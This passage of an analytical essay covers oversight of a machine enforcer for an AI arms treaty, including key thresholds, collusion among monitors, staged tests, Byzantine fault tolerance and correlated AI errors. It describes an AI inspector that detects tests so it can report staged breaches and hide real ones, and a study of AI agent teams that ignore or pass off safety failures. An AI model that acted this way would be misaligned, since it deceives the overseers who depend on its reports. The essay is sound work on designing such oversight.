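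### Five states and their keys

Suppose five states each hold a digital key, and the enforcer can punish only when enough of them consent. Each state has a 10 percent chance of being corruptible, in which case it will consent to an unjustified punishment. Each has a 20 percent chance of refusing a justified one, out of fear or out of friendship with the accused. The states decide independently.

If three of the five states must consent, misuse requires at least three corrupt states. There are ten ways to choose three states out of five, so the chance that exactly three are corrupt is 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9², or 0.81 percent. Four or five corrupt states add 0.05 percent, for a total of about 0.86 percent. A justified punishment fails if at least three states refuse. If each state has a 0.2 chance of refusing, the same calculation gives 5.8 percent.

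| Consents required | Misuse succeeds | Justified punishment fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 0.03% |
| 2 | 8.1% | 0.67% |
| 3 | 0.86% | 5.8% |
| 4 | 0.046% | 26% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 67% |

The best number of consents to require depends on how much worse it is to punish an innocent state than to let a guilty one go. Requiring four consents instead of three cuts misuse by 0.81 percentage points but raises failure by 20.5 points. If attempts at misuse are as common as real breaches, the fourth consent is worthwhile only if misuse is more than 25 times as harmful as failure, and a fifth only if it is more than about 900 times as harmful. Three consents seem right for a penalty that suspends some computing power for a week. Four might be better for one that fires missiles. Unanimity would be right only for an action so dangerous that the enforcer should almost never take it.

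Madison thought that an executive with an absolute veto over laws might lack the firmness to use it on ordinary occasions and might abuse it on extraordinary ones.

The table's figures apply only if all five states judge neutrally, but one of them may be the accused. If A is accused, holds a key and always refuses to punish itself, three of the other four must consent under the three-consent rule, and the chance of failure rises from 5.8 to 18 percent. With four consents required, it rises to 59 percent, and a unanimity rule would never punish A. The obvious remedy is to suspend A's key in its own case and lower the number of consents to match. But someone must then decide which state is the accused, and A may claim that B broke the agreement.

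The default when the states can't agree also matters. Montesquieu expected three powers that check one another to come to rest, in "a state of repose or inaction", and trusted that events would force them to move together. Under the launcher agreement, inaction means that the cheat keeps its launchers. A and B could reverse this default by using chips that run only while several governments keep approving their licences, an option that Scher and colleagues mention but leave out of their draft. A deadlock would then shut the chips down, but wrongful refusals could also shut down an honest state's chips. If three of five states had to renew A's licence every month, and each independently wrongly refused with probability 0.2, an honest A would have about an even chance of losing its computing power within a year.

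### Several modules from one developer

The cheapest way to divide a machine enforcer would be for one company to build it in parts. One model would count launchers, a second would judge the evidence and a third would control the penalty. Each would run on its own computers, without access to the others' tools.

Montesquieu had seen something similar in Venice, where one council made the laws, another carried them out and a third judged. All three drew their members from the same body of nobles, which made them "almost one and the same power". He granted that the Venetian tribunals moderated one another to some extent, as the company's modules would. A hacker who took over the counting model could file false reports but couldn't punish anyone, and if the penalty model developed a strange aim in training, it would still need a case to act on.

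The division gives almost no protection against the company itself. Madison wanted each branch of government to have little say in choosing the other branches' members and no control over their pay. The company chooses all the modules when it trains them, supplies the computing power they run on and can replace any of them with an update. If the company is corrupt, all three modules are corrupt together, so a 10 percent chance of a corrupt company raises the chance of wrongful punishment from 0.1 percent back to 10 percent.

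Madison allowed one exception to his rule on appointments, for judges, because he thought those who serve for life soon stop feeling dependent on whoever appointed them. The equivalent for a machine would be to lock the judging model after installation so that the company couldn't change it. But the company made the model, while a president only selects a judge, so locking the model would protect it from later pressure without removing a bias or backdoor already inside.

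Modules can count as separate powers only if separate parties train, run and update them. B might build the system that looks for A's launchers, and A the one that looks for B's, while a third state is responsible for the judging model. Each builder would then have a motive to resist interference from the others, as Madison wanted for the branches of government. This would cost more, and the judging model would have to handle exaggerated accusations from both sides, as courts do.

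### The power to amend

Whoever can amend the rules can recombine detection, judgement and punishment, however carefully A and B divide them. Madison considered the legislature the most dangerous branch in a republic for a related reason. Its powers are broad and hard to define, so it can hide an encroachment on the other branches inside a complicated measure, while overreach by a judge or an executive would be easier to detect.

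A machine enforcer also lets someone change the rules unannounced, through a software update. If an update changes what the counting model recognises as a launcher, it changes the limit of 100, just as a new treaty clause would. Suppose that punishment needs three of the five keys but the developer can install updates alone. A corrupt developer could then rewrite the program that checks the keys. If there is a 10 percent chance that the developer is corrupt, the risk rises from the 0.86 percent in the table to almost 11 percent. Updates therefore need at least as many consents as the most dangerous action the machine can take, and the states have to be able to confirm that the machine is running the update they approved.

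Requiring more consents for amendments brings back deadlock. If all five states must approve a needed change, and each independently refuses with probability 0.2, the change fails about two times out of three, and the agreement will gradually stop fitting the weapons it covers. Madison proposed limiting the legislature's power by splitting it into two chambers chosen in different ways. States could similarly require both a majority of governments and a separate technical panel to approve each update. This makes it harder for one faction to capture the process, but it also adds another point at which a needed update can fail.

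A rule that requires the consent of several parties protects no one when all of them agree. In the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, an amendment takes effect when the Executive Council agrees on it, and the other parties can only recommend amendments. A state that wants to leave must give a year's notice and then surrender or disable its large clusters of AI chips. It can still be attacked if there is credible evidence that it is working towards superintelligence. American and Chinese vetoes would protect the two powers from each other, but a third state would have no defence inside the treaty against a change that both of them wanted.

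## Guardians who watch one another

Keys and vetoes stop a guardian from acting alone, but somebody still has to notice when it breaks the rules and respond. In a ladder of oversight, each guardian oversees the one below it, so nobody oversees the guardian at the top. A circle of mutual checks avoids this gap because the guardians oversee one another.

### From a ladder to a circle

In Hurwicz's circle of three guards, guard 1 watches the treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 also watches guard 3. Hurwicz says this works if "watching" means successfully making the other guard behave truthfully, which is a strong assumption.

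The criminologist John Braithwaite argues for circles of guardians who watch one another on republican grounds. Republicans, in this sense, think that people are free only if nobody has unchecked power over them. In *Accountability and Responsibility Through Restorative Justice* (Braithwaite, 2006), he warns that hierarchies often fail at the top, because police departments and whole states tend to rot from the top down. His subject is restorative justice, in which victims, offenders and their families meet to decide how to repair the harm from a crime. A prosecutor can step in if such a meeting abuses its power. A court, the press or a human rights group can check the prosecutor, and another meeting can do so by reporting a complaint to an ombudsman.

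In Braithwaite's circle every guardian can check every other, whereas each of Hurwicz's guards has only one watcher. Suppose there are five guardians, each with an independent 10 percent chance of being corrupt. If one of them steals in a ring like Hurwicz's, there is a 10 percent chance that its only watcher is corrupt too. If all four of the others watch the thief, the chance that they are all corrupt is 0.01 percent. But the circle has 20 pairs of watcher and watched, compared with 5 in the ring, and each pair is an opportunity to steal secrets or make a false accusation.

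Braithwaite cites a survey by Declan Roche of 25 restorative justice programmes in six countries. Roche found that people in the meetings did more to hold one another to account than the courts and prosecutors above them. The participants more often prevented outcomes that were too harsh, while the courts and prosecutors more often prevented outcomes that were too lenient. Braithwaite also warns that people who meet face to face can slip into groupthink, so he wants each group to answer to other groups. Roche's findings are modest evidence for A and B, because the people in these meetings usually live under the same government, whose police can step in if the meeting fails.

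### When a conspiracy pays

Suppose each of Hurwicz's three guards has a post worth 100 and loses it if exposed. Guard 1 could steal 60 by himself, but guard 2 would expose him, and he would lose more than he gained. Now suppose the three together could empty the treasury, which holds 360. Everyone outside would notice and all three would lose their posts, but each would leave with 120. The circle can therefore prevent an open theft by all three only while the prize is worth less than 300, the combined value of their posts.

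A theft that outsiders would not notice is harder to prevent. Guard 1 could steal the 60, give 20 to each of the others, and all three would keep their posts. Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, criticises Hurwicz's circle because its members have indirect control over their own monitors. Guard 3 ought to report guard 2 for taking the bribe, but only guard 1, who stole the money, is watching guard 3.

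Rewards for exposing a thief might break up these deals, but Strulovici shows that the rewards have to keep growing. In his model, each guard can investigate the one before and take a bribe to hide what he finds. If guard 1 would lose a post worth 100 to him, he will pay up to 100 for silence, so guard 2's reward for exposing him must be at least 100. But that reward tempts guard 2 to accuse guard 1 without investigating. If guard 3 catches 90 percent of false accusations, the penalty for making one must be at least 100 ÷ 0.9, or about 111. Guard 2 would then pay guard 3 up to 111 for silence, so guard 3's reward must be at least 111, and so on. Guard 12's reward must be at least 287, and guard 52's at least about 19,400.

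Strulovici proves that no system with a limit on its rewards can produce honest, collusion-free monitoring if investigations sometimes miss wrongdoing, neighbours can strike deals, and nobody has ethical motives. He concludes that institutions depend on some people behaving ethically. He also notes that placing two or more monitors at each step might make collusion harder.

The guardians would have far more to gain from conspiring if they controlled a machine with hard power over every state. Whoever seized it could rule everyone else, and nobody outside would be strong enough to remove the conspirators from their posts.

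One response is to give more parties something to lose. *Guarding the Guardians* (Guimaraes and Sheedy, 2017) models rulers with nobody above them. In the model, sharing power lets rulers commit to laws they would otherwise break, because more people then benefit from the existing order and want to defend it. In the example, each additional guard a plot needs raises the prize required to tempt the plotters by 100. A prize of 10,000 is therefore safe only if a plot needs more than 100 guards to succeed. If any 61 of 120 guards could seize it, each plotter would get about 164, and the circle would fail.

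Conspirators also face a commitment problem. If each of the three guards expects a 40 percent chance that the others will cheat him out of his share, his share of the 360 is worth only 72 to him, and the total prize must exceed 500 to tempt him. Rival states have good reason to expect cheating, since whichever of them ended up holding the weapons would not have to share. Unfortunately, a machine that could enforce a treaty between the states could also solve this problem by enforcing the conspirators' bargain.

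The more dependable solution is to limit what the machine can do. If it can only suspend some computing power for a week, capturing it is worth much less, and a few guardians with valuable posts may be enough.

### Why anyone would punish

The example assumed that guard 2 would automatically expose a thief. But a state that exposes a powerful neighbour may lose trade or invite revenge, while every state benefits from the exposure. Each state would therefore prefer to leave the job to another.

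The political scientist Robert Axelrod studied this problem in *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986). He simulated 20 players who could cheat, which gained the cheat 3 points and took 1 from every other player. Any player who saw the cheating could punish it, but the punisher lost 2 points and the cheat lost 9. Strategies that scored well spread through the population. Because punishers lost points, players tended to stop punishing, and in two of Axelrod's five runs cheating had taken over by the end. He then added a metanorm, a rule that players could also punish anyone who saw cheating and failed to punish it. With the metanorm, the norm against cheating held in all five runs.

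Galán and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, rebuilt the simulation and found that running it for longer or slightly changing its parameters could reverse the result. The model also stops the regress by assuming that a single trait determines how readily a player punishes both cheats and bystanders, so it needs no third rule for punishing those who ignore bystanders. But a government might be willing to punish a cheat and still be unwilling to quarrel with an ally that ignored the cheating.

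Game theorists have a way to make punishment worthwhile without relying on such a trait. Players who meet repeatedly can follow a rule that everyone punishes whoever last broke the rules, and that refusing to punish counts as breaking them. Suppose each state earns 10 a round from an agreement. Sanctioning a cheat lowers each of the other states' earnings by 4 a round for three rounds, and a state that refuses to take part becomes the next target and earns nothing for three rounds. Over four rounds, a state that joins the sanctions earns 6, 6, 6 and 10, while one that refuses earns 10, 0, 0 and 0. Joining is better as long as the state values each round at more than 40 percent of the round before.

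This rule covers every level at once, so it needs no top guardian. But it works only if there is a next round in which the others can still punish. A state that could gain hard power over the rest in a single move would have no reason to fear punishment.

The harshest strategy of this kind, the grim trigger, ends cooperation forever after one violation. Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied how communities manage shared fisheries, forests and water, found no case of it in the field. In her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (Ostrom, 2009), she reports that the arrangements that lasted usually started with very small penalties and raised them for repeat offenders. For A and B, small first penalties would also limit the damage from a mistaken first verdict.

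Revenge is a further obstacle. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014), in *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing*, model an official who can threaten to retaliate against a monitor. If the authorities investigate only when the monitor reports something, the official can infer from any investigation who reported him, so the authorities have to respond less predictably. Suppose B reports A in 5 percent of months, and inspectors visit A after every report and in a random 20 percent of the other months. Only about one visit in five then follows a report, so A has less reason to blame B. Hiding the source of a report is difficult in Hurwicz's ring, where each guard knows who is watching him.

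### Fines and promises in the laboratory

Experimenters can test whether real people will punish others at their own expense. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) did so in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, a title taken from Hobbes, who thought that agreements without a sword behind them were mere words. They put people in groups of eight. In each round, everyone divided tokens between a safe investment and a shared resource which, like a fishery, paid less per token the more heavily the group used it. A group earned the most by putting a total of 36 tokens into the resource, but theory predicted that selfish members would together put in 64. Groups that had no way to talk or punish put in even more.

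In other versions, members could talk to one another, pay a small fee to fine another member, or do both. No outsider enforced their agreements. The table shows what share of the possible gain from the resource the groups achieved when each member had 25 tokens a round.

| What members could do | Share of possible gain | After the cost of fines |
|---|---|---|
| Only invest | 21% | 21% |
| Talk once | 55% | 55% |
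| Talk repeatedly | 73% | 73% |
| Fine one another without talking | 37% | 9% |
| Talk once and choose to use fines | 93% | 90% |

People paid to punish others, although a purely selfish player would have left this to someone else. Most of the fines fell on heavy users, but some looked like revenge. Without an agreement, the fines cost more than they achieved. The groups that agreed on a target and adopted their own system of fines did best and rarely had to use it. But these groups chose to adopt fines, so they may have been more cooperative from the start.

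Later experiments suggest that talking matters more than fines. *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010) reports on one by Ostrom and others in which players moved figures around a screen to harvest tokens. Communication did more good than penalties. In *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance*, fines did not raise cooperation, whether or not people could also make agreements, but agreements worked well without fines.

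Field evidence also suggests that groups can police themselves. More than 70 percent of the 25 farmer-run irrigation systems that Ostrom describes performed well, compared with 40 percent of the 12 run by governments. The farmers may have had easier systems to run, but they did not need a ruler to enforce their rules.

These findings support a circle whose members negotiate clear rules before they start punishing one another. They support a circle that guards weapons less strongly, because no one in the laboratory could become too strong to fine, and a farmer who takes too much water doesn't gain the power to conquer the other farmers.

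### Testing the monitor with staged violations

The economist David Rahman found a way to keep a monitor honest without a second monitor. In his example in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2012), a restaurant owner, Ann, hires Bob to check every night that the money in the till matches the bills. If she pays him a bonus for finding a mismatch, he can report one without counting. If she pays him the same whatever he reports, he needn't count either. So Ann secretly takes money from the till on some nights. She pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch on those nights and no mismatch on the others, so he has to count to be sure of being paid.

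An honest coordinator could test an inspector of A's launchers in the same way. In one month out of ten, chosen at random, it secretly asks A to display a 101st launcher. Suppose looking takes effort worth 1 to the inspector, and the coordinator pays 1.11 for a correct report of no breach and 10 for a correct report of a breach. An inspector who looks expects 0.9 × 1.11 + 0.1 × 10 ≈ 2, or about 1 after subtracting the effort. One who always reports no breach expects 0.9 × 1.11 ≈ 1, and one who always reports a breach expects 0.1 × 10 = 1. Looking is therefore about as good as guessing, and slightly higher payments make it better.

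Organisations already use this method. American airport security superimposes images of bombs on X-ray screens, and government investigators have smuggled nuclear material across the border to test the guards.

Rahman also proves a general result that addresses the regress. If an inspector's shortcut changes the pattern of reports in any situation, the coordinator can arrange that situation from time to time and make the shortcut unprofitable. If the shortcut never changes the pattern, whatever A does, it catches A's violations as well as proper monitoring would, and nobody needs to prevent it. The same applies to a shortcut within the shortcut. Because the inspector has a finite number of possible behaviours, the sequence must end with one that detects A's violations and leaves the inspector no profitable shortcut that would go undetected.

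The result depends on several conditions:

- The coordinator must keep its promises and keep its tests secret. Neither the inspector nor A could do the coordinator's job, because each would gain by cheating the other.
- Payments may have to be very large. If only one month in a thousand includes a staged breach, the reward for correctly reporting one rises to 1,000.
- The inspector and A must not collude. A could tell the inspector, or sell it the information, when a breach is only a test. Rahman acknowledges this weakness, and Strulovici adds that the coordinator and A could also collude.

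Rahman does not think the coordinator always has to be monitored. In a version with two workers, the payments among the monitor and workers add up to zero, so the coordinator gains nothing by lying. But this works only if the coordinator doesn't care who wins, and A and B would struggle to find one like that. If A staged its own tests instead, it could call any real launcher a test once the inspector had found it. To prevent this, A would have to lodge a sealed record of each test beforehand, with a strict limit on the number of records.

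A machine inspector raises a further difficulty, because recent models often suspect that they are being tested. An inspector that could tell staged breaches from real ones could report the staged ones and hide the real ones. Suspicion alone would do no harm here, since an inspector that thought any breach might be staged would have a reason to report them all.

Suppose the inspector gains 20 by hiding a real breach and loses 100 by hiding a staged one. It should expect to gain from hiding a breach only if it believes the chance that the breach is staged is below one in six. If there are 100 staged breaches for every real one, the inspector has to be very good at telling them apart to gain from hiding any. A clue that appears in every real breach but in only 1 in 100 staged ones would leave even odds that the breach is staged, so the inspector would still report it. If the clue appears in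 only 1 in 1,000 staged breaches, that chance falls to 9 percent, and the inspector can expect to gain by hiding the breach.

The tests therefore have to be numerous and leave few reliable clues, but they don't have to copy real violations perfectly. If nobody offered bribes during tests, a bribe would be a clue that the violation was real, so the coordinator would have to stage bribes too. Police departments have similarly set up fake gambling operations to see whether officers would demand protection money. The reward would also have to motivate the machine. If it doesn't, developers could train the machine on staged breaches, but they would then be relying on its learned habits, and Rahman's proof would no longer apply.

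### How many liars a circle can survive

Even honest guardians can fail if liars among them give them conflicting reports. If B hears that A has cheated and C hears that A hasn't, B may impose sanctions alone. Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease worked out how many liars a group can tolerate in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982). They imagined generals around a city who communicate by messenger and must agree on whether to attack, although some are traitors.

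Suppose one guardian inspects A and sends each of the others a report of either "breach" or "clear". The honest guardians who receive a report must all act the same way, and if the inspecting guardian is honest, they must act on what it sent. Guardians can pass on what they have heard, but they can't prove who said it.

Three guardians can't achieve this if one of them may be a liar. Suppose guardian 1 reports a breach to guardian 2, but guardian 3 says that guardian 1 told it "clear". Guardian 2 can't tell which of them is lying. Guardian 1 may be honest, so guardian 2 has to act on "breach". But if guardian 1 is the liar, it may have sent "clear" to guardian 3, which then has to act on "clear" for the same reason. The two honest guardians act differently, which breaks the first guarantee.

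A fourth guardian solves the problem. Guardian 1 sends its report to the other three, they tell one another what they received, and each follows the majority. If guardian 1 honestly reports a breach and guardian 4 lies about it, guardians 2 and 3 each have two messages of "breach" and one of "clear", so both act on the breach. If guardian 1 is the liar and sends different reports, the other three are honest and exchange them accurately, so they all have the same list and reach the same decision.

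In general, tolerating *f* liars takes at least 3*f* + 1 guardians, which means four for one liar, seven for two and ten for three. The proof relies on the fact that three guardians cannot tolerate one liar. If six could tolerate two liars, then three could tolerate one by each playing the parts of two of the six.

Signatures that nobody can forge remove this limit, so the honest members can reach the same decision however many of the others lie. Suppose guardian 1 sends a signed "breach" to guardian 2 and a signed "clear" to guardian 3. When guardians 2 and 3 compare messages, they have proof that guardian 1 lied, and both can follow a default that the group chose in advance.

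This assumes that members can tell when a message has failed to arrive. If a liar can stay silent, or a hostile state can delay messages for an unknown time, a group of *n* members can't wait for more than *n* − *f* replies. The missing *f* may be honest members with slow connections, while *f* of those who replied may be liars. For the honest replies to outnumber the false ones, *n* − 2*f* must be greater than *f*, so the group again needs at least 3*f* + 1 members, even with signatures. Since A might be able to jam B's satellites, the states should plan for the larger number.

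Signatures also can't make a report true. If guardian 1 sends everyone the same signed, false report of a breach, the honest guardians will all agree on the lie. To avoid this, several guardians have to inspect A for themselves. If *f* of the inspectors may lie and the honest ones make no mistakes, 2*f* + 1 inspectors are enough for a majority vote to be correct.

All these results take *f* as given, but it is the number A and B would find hardest to estimate. Conspirators would try to exceed it, and a defect shared by several members could exceed it without any conspiracy. A circle therefore replaces trust in any one member with trust that not too many will conspire or fail together. B may find this easier to accept than trusting A or a single machine, because B knows that it is honest itself. In a circle of four, B only has to believe that A could not win over either C or D.

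## Why several guardians can fail together

C and D could also fail B without siding with A, by making the same honest mistake. Layers of oversight, divided powers and circles of mutual checks all work best when guardians fail independently. Every example above that multiplied one guardian's 10 percent chance of failing by the next one's depends on that independence.

In a common-cause failure, several checks fail together for one shared reason. John Downer opens a paper on redundancy in aviation with an incident from June 24, 1982, when a British Airways Boeing 747 flew into volcanic ash over the Indian Ocean and began to lose power from all four engines. An airliner has several engines so that it can survive the loss of one, but all four of these were taking in the same ash-filled air.

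### What a shared cause does to the arithmetic

If three checkers each miss 10 percent of the enforcer's abuses and fail independently, all three miss the same abuse 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1 percent of the time. But suppose a fifth of each checker's failures come from a shared cause, such as a kind of camouflage that none of them has seen before. All three then miss 2 percent of abuses for that reason. Each checker independently misses about 8.2 percent of the other 98 percent, which keeps its total at 10 percent, and all three miss about 0.05 percent of them. Altogether, about 2 percent of abuses get past all three checkers, roughly twenty times as many as if they failed independently.

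The difference appears only when someone compares the checkers' mistakes, because each checker on its own still misses 10 percent of abuses. If the first checker has missed an abuse, the chance that the second misses it too is about 27 percent instead of 10. If both have missed it, the chance that the third does too is 77 percent. Adding seven more checkers of the same kind would leave the chance that they all miss an abuse at 2 percent.

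A shared cause of corruption raises the risk most in the arrangements that look safest. When five states hold keys and all five must consent, the chance of misuse is 0.001 percent if each state independently has a 10 percent chance of being corruptible. If a fifth of that 10 percent comes from a shared cause, such as one supplier that made all the key systems, the chance of misuse rises to 2 percent. Under the three-consent rule it rises from 0.86 to about 2.5 percent, so requiring all five consents is now only slightly safer than requiring three. Where a single corrupt guardian is enough to cause harm, shared causes reduce the risk slightly, because they make failures more likely to happen together. The chance that at least one of three bodies is corrupt, and so able to spare a guilty state, falls from 27 to 24 percent.

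### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Engineers have tried to make software reliable by having separate programmers write several versions of a program and letting the versions vote. The method, called N-version programming, dates from 1978. The Airbus A310 used two programs to control parts of its wings, and Swedish railways used two in their signalling, with the lights turning red whenever the programs disagreed. Comparing two programs catches an error in one of them, but not if the other has the same error.

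Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the work with one another. The task, from an aerospace company, was to decide from radar reflections whether an object was a threat and whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the answers with those of a program they had good reason to trust.

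Each program was very reliable on its own. Six never failed, and the worst was right more than 99 percent of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 tests, when about 126 such tests would be expected if the programs failed independently. On two tests, eight failed at once.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of these cases. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which is true in theory but fails when a computer rounds its numbers. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification was to blame for either mistake. All the shared faults they had found by then involved programs from both universities, so having programmers work in separate places had not prevented them. The program by the most experienced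 real-time programmer also shared several faults with others.

Voting was still worthwhile. The published counts imply that an average program failed on about 700 tests in a million, while two out of three randomly chosen programs failed together on about 37. A vote among three was therefore about 19 times as reliable as one program, but it would have been more than 600 times as reliable if the programs had failed independently. A designer who assumed independence would have badly overestimated the system's safety.

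The experiment covered one small task, with programs of at most about 1,000 lines, and Knight and Leveson warned that other programs might behave differently. They suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places. Ordinary testing might also remove the unusual mistakes first and leave the common ones.

Writing many versions of a program used to be expensive. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that language models have made it cheap and that people are experimenting with the approach again. But if one model writes every version, a weakness in geometry could lead to the same error in all of them.

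### Three ways that more guards can mean less security

Scott Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* gives three reasons why extra guards may make nuclear sites less secure. An added guard can make all the others fail, guards can leave the work to one another, and the people they protect can start taking greater risks.

Sagan illustrates shared failure with jet engines, in a passage that Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reprints. A second engine keeps a plane in the air if the first stops, but either engine can catch fire and destroy the other. Sagan assumes that 40 percent of engine failures are of this kind. If each engine fails on 1 percent of flights (an invented figure, far too high for real engines), the chance of a crash is 1 percent with one engine, 0.8 percent with two and 1.2 percent with three. Boeing used a similar analysis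 when it gave the 777 two engines instead of three or more.

Like the engine fire, a guard at a nuclear site who secretly works for the attackers can make the other guards fail too. In an example by Bunn, five guards face three attackers, and a single traitor among the five puts the whole force in serious trouble. A force of 20 could probably survive one traitor, so adding guards can help. But hiring them in a hurry makes traitors more likely. After September 2001, American regulators ordered nuclear plants to increase security, and a rushed order like this can weaken every guard on a site at once. Bunn cites interviews with guards and other evidence suggesting that some plants made their existing guards work longer hours, checked recruits' backgrounds less thoroughly and held down pay.

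A backup can even cause the kind of false alarm it is supposed to prevent. A 2009 blog post by Geoff Forden, also called *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, retells a case from Sagan's book *The Limits of Safety*. The United States relied on a radar at Thule, in Greenland, to warn of Soviet missiles, and feared that an attack might begin by destroying it. The air force kept a B-52 bomber circling overhead so that its crew could report whether silence from the radar meant an attack or a broken connection. The bomber crashed about seven miles from the base. If it had hit the radar, commanders might have concluded that a nuclear attack had begun. A and B could face the same danger if the system that monitors their enforcer's communications could also cut off those communications.

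The second mechanism, shirking, affects people more than machine parts, because people may make less effort when they know others are doing the same job. Norman, in *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004), gives the example of NASA's Genesis spacecraft. It crashed in 2004, apparently because someone had installed switches upside down, although more than 100 people had taken part in its reviews. Norman suspects that having so many reviewers contributed to the failure.

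Sagan's main example of risk-taking is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in January 1986 after two rubber seals failed in a booster rocket. The second seal was a backup for the first. The night before the launch, engineers worried that cold weather would make the first seal slow to close. Four senior managers at the company that built the booster had wanted to postpone, but they changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them of the second seal. The cold then disabled both. Other writers, however, blame pressure to launch, or procedures that had made familiar dangers seem acceptable. A and B would make the managers' mistake if they gave an enforcer control of missiles because three models check its decisions, when one new kind of decoy could fool all three.

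These mechanisms may not be equally dangerous. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan) tests them in a computer simulation of a guarded site. Shared failure alone was enough to make extra guards reduce security. As the force outgrew the managers' ability to vet it, traitors got in, security fell, and the managers responded by hiring still more guards. Shirking wasted effort and made this worse. Risk-taking did no harm alone, but it left the site more exposed to a shared failure. The simulation shows what follows from Sagan's ideas, but it contains no data from real sites. *Redundancy in Designs* (Yellman, 2006) argues that Sagan overstated the pitfalls, and it distinguishes failures that spread from one component to another, like the engine fire, from those with a common outside cause, like the cold. A and B could stop a failure from spreading by keeping the guardians' computers apart,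 but this would do nothing about a decoy that fools each guardian separately.

### AI models choose the same wrong answers

If several AI models checked an enforcer, the value of having more than one would depend on how often they made the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how hundreds of models answered multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, it took the questions both got wrong and measured how often they chose the same wrong answer.

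| Collection of results | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Random guessing is an easy standard to exceed, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and even people who had never met would agree on them more often than chance predicts. But the reason for the agreement hardly matters to an overseer.

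Models from different companies were only slightly less likely to make the same mistakes. Sharing a developer raised agreement on wrong answers by about 7 percentage points in the first collection and 2 in the second. In the second collection, when two models of average accuracy from different companies were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. More accurate models also agreed more on their mistakes, even when they came from different developers.

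Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that allows for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90 percent of the time will agree on most questions even if they have nothing in common. With four possible answers, they will both be right on 81 percent and will happen to choose the same wrong answer on another 0.3 percent. Goel and colleagues subtract this expected agreement from the actual agreement and divide the result by the most it could have been:

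*κ* = (actual agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If the two models actually agree on 90 percent of questions, *κ* is (0.9 − 0.813) / (1 − 0.813), or about 0.46. Independent models score 0 and identical ones can score up to 1. The full version also uses the probability each model assigns to every answer.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. More capable models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions explained little of this trend, and switching to a different kind of network may not be enough to prevent it.

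In the same study, nine models judged the answers of 39 others without seeing the correct answers. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this was deserved, since models that resemble a good judge tend to be good too, but a clear effect remained after accounting for accuracy. One of Alibaba's Qwen models judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71 percent of the time and a Llama model from Meta 67 percent. On the multiple-choice version of the test, the Llama model scored higher, 51 percent to 41. An inspectorate that resembles the enforcer may likewise approve the enforcer's errors because it would have made the same ones.

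The models in both studies date from early 2025 or before, and answering exam questions is a very different task from finding launchers. If the trend has continued, today's far more capable models will be harder to combine into a useful panel.

### Teams that leave safety to someone else

Unlike spare engines, AI agents can take into account that they are working with others. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents take less responsibility in a group. One task was to write a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose between lives and money. Either a single agent did the whole job, or a manager agent divided it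 among eight others that ran on the same model.

The teams' programs generally caught fewer cases. The gap was 59 percentage points with Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, about 35 points with two others, and 5 or less with the two least capable. But capability didn't predict the gap in general. On a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the others ranged from 12 to 17.

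Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, so they noticed its failures less often. When they did notice one, they were more likely to ignore it, excuse it or treat it as another agent's problem. To estimate how much this mattered, Srinivasan and colleagues compared single-agent and team runs in which the agents had behaved alike in testing the program, finding harm and trying to fix it. The average gap between single agents and teams shrank from 24 points to 4, which suggests that these behaviours explain 84 percent of it. The link was much weaker in the news task. Another Claude model classified the behaviours from transcripts. It had to support each finding with a quotation, but it may have made mistakes that the agents' own model would share.

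The table shows the average improvement over an ordinary team on the sepsis task.

| Arrangement | More cases caught | Share explained by testing, finding and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| One agent working alone | 24 points | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 13 points | 74% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 points | 76% |
| Team with a written safety specification | 15 points | 6% |
| Team with both a lead and a specification | 32 points | 62% |

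The safety lead was one of the eight agents. It was responsible for the whole program and was allowed to change any part of it. The specification hardly affected whether agents tested anything, but it seems to have made their decisions more cautious. Only the combination of the safety lead and the specification worked reliably across models. The group chat helped only some models. Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every agent that it was personally responsible for safety didn't reliably help either.

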